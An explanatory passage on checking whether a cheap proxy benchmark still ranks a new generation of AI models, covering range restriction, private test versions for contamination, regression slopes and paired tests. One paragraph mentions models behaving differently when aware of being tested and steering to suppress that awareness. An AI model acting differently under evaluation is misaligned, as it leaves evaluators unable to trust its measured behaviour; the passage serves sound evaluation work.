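Before using an old ranking method on a new generation of models, an evaluator can check how widely the new models' proxy scores are spread, which requires no data from the target evaluation. If the formula for range restriction predicts a low correlation between proxy and target scores among these models, the proxy may still separate them from older models, but it won't reliably rank them against each other.

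The evaluator can check whether models were trained on the proxy's test cases by asking developers what they trained on and by writing a new, private version of the proxy. The ranking stays the same if every model's score drops by the same amount on the private version, but if some models drop several places, their public scores probably reflect training on cases similar to the public ones.

To check whether models' awareness of being tested affects the ranking, an evaluator can similarly run the same models on a version that is obviously a test and on a realistic one, perhaps built from real conversations, and see whether the order changes. Evaluators with access to a model's internals can also use what Apollo Research calls white-box steering, for instance to suppress the model's sense that it is being tested and see whether it behaves differently.

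The most direct check is to run the costly test on some of the new models, after writing down what the proxy predicts for each. Schultzberg suggests plotting the measured results against the predictions and fitting a line, which should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. If only the intercept differs, the predictions are too high or too low overall, but the ranking may still be good. A slope near 0 means the proxy no longer helps to rank the models.

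Slopes are also better than correlations for comparing generations, because a narrower range of proxy scores lowers the correlation but not the slope. But slopes are hard to estimate when the new models' proxy scores are close together. In the earlier example, 36 old models would give a slope of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.1, while 25 new models with 40% of the spread would give a standard error of 0.3. Even a drop in slope from 0.8 to 0.3 could then be due to chance.

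An evaluator who can run only ten costly tests could use them on five separate pairs of new models, with very different proxy scores within each pair, and check whether the target results match the predicted order. A useless proxy would pass, by getting all five pairs right, only 3% of the time. If the old relationship still holds and the models in each pair are two of the old panel's standard deviations apart, the proxy passes 86% of the time, ignoring noise in the target results. But if the new models' proxy scores have only 40% of the old panel's spread, pairs two of the new group's standard deviations apart would pass only 28% of the time, even with the old relationship intact. Failing would then be weak evidence that the relationship has changed, but the evaluator would still have no good reason to trust the proxy's order within that generation.
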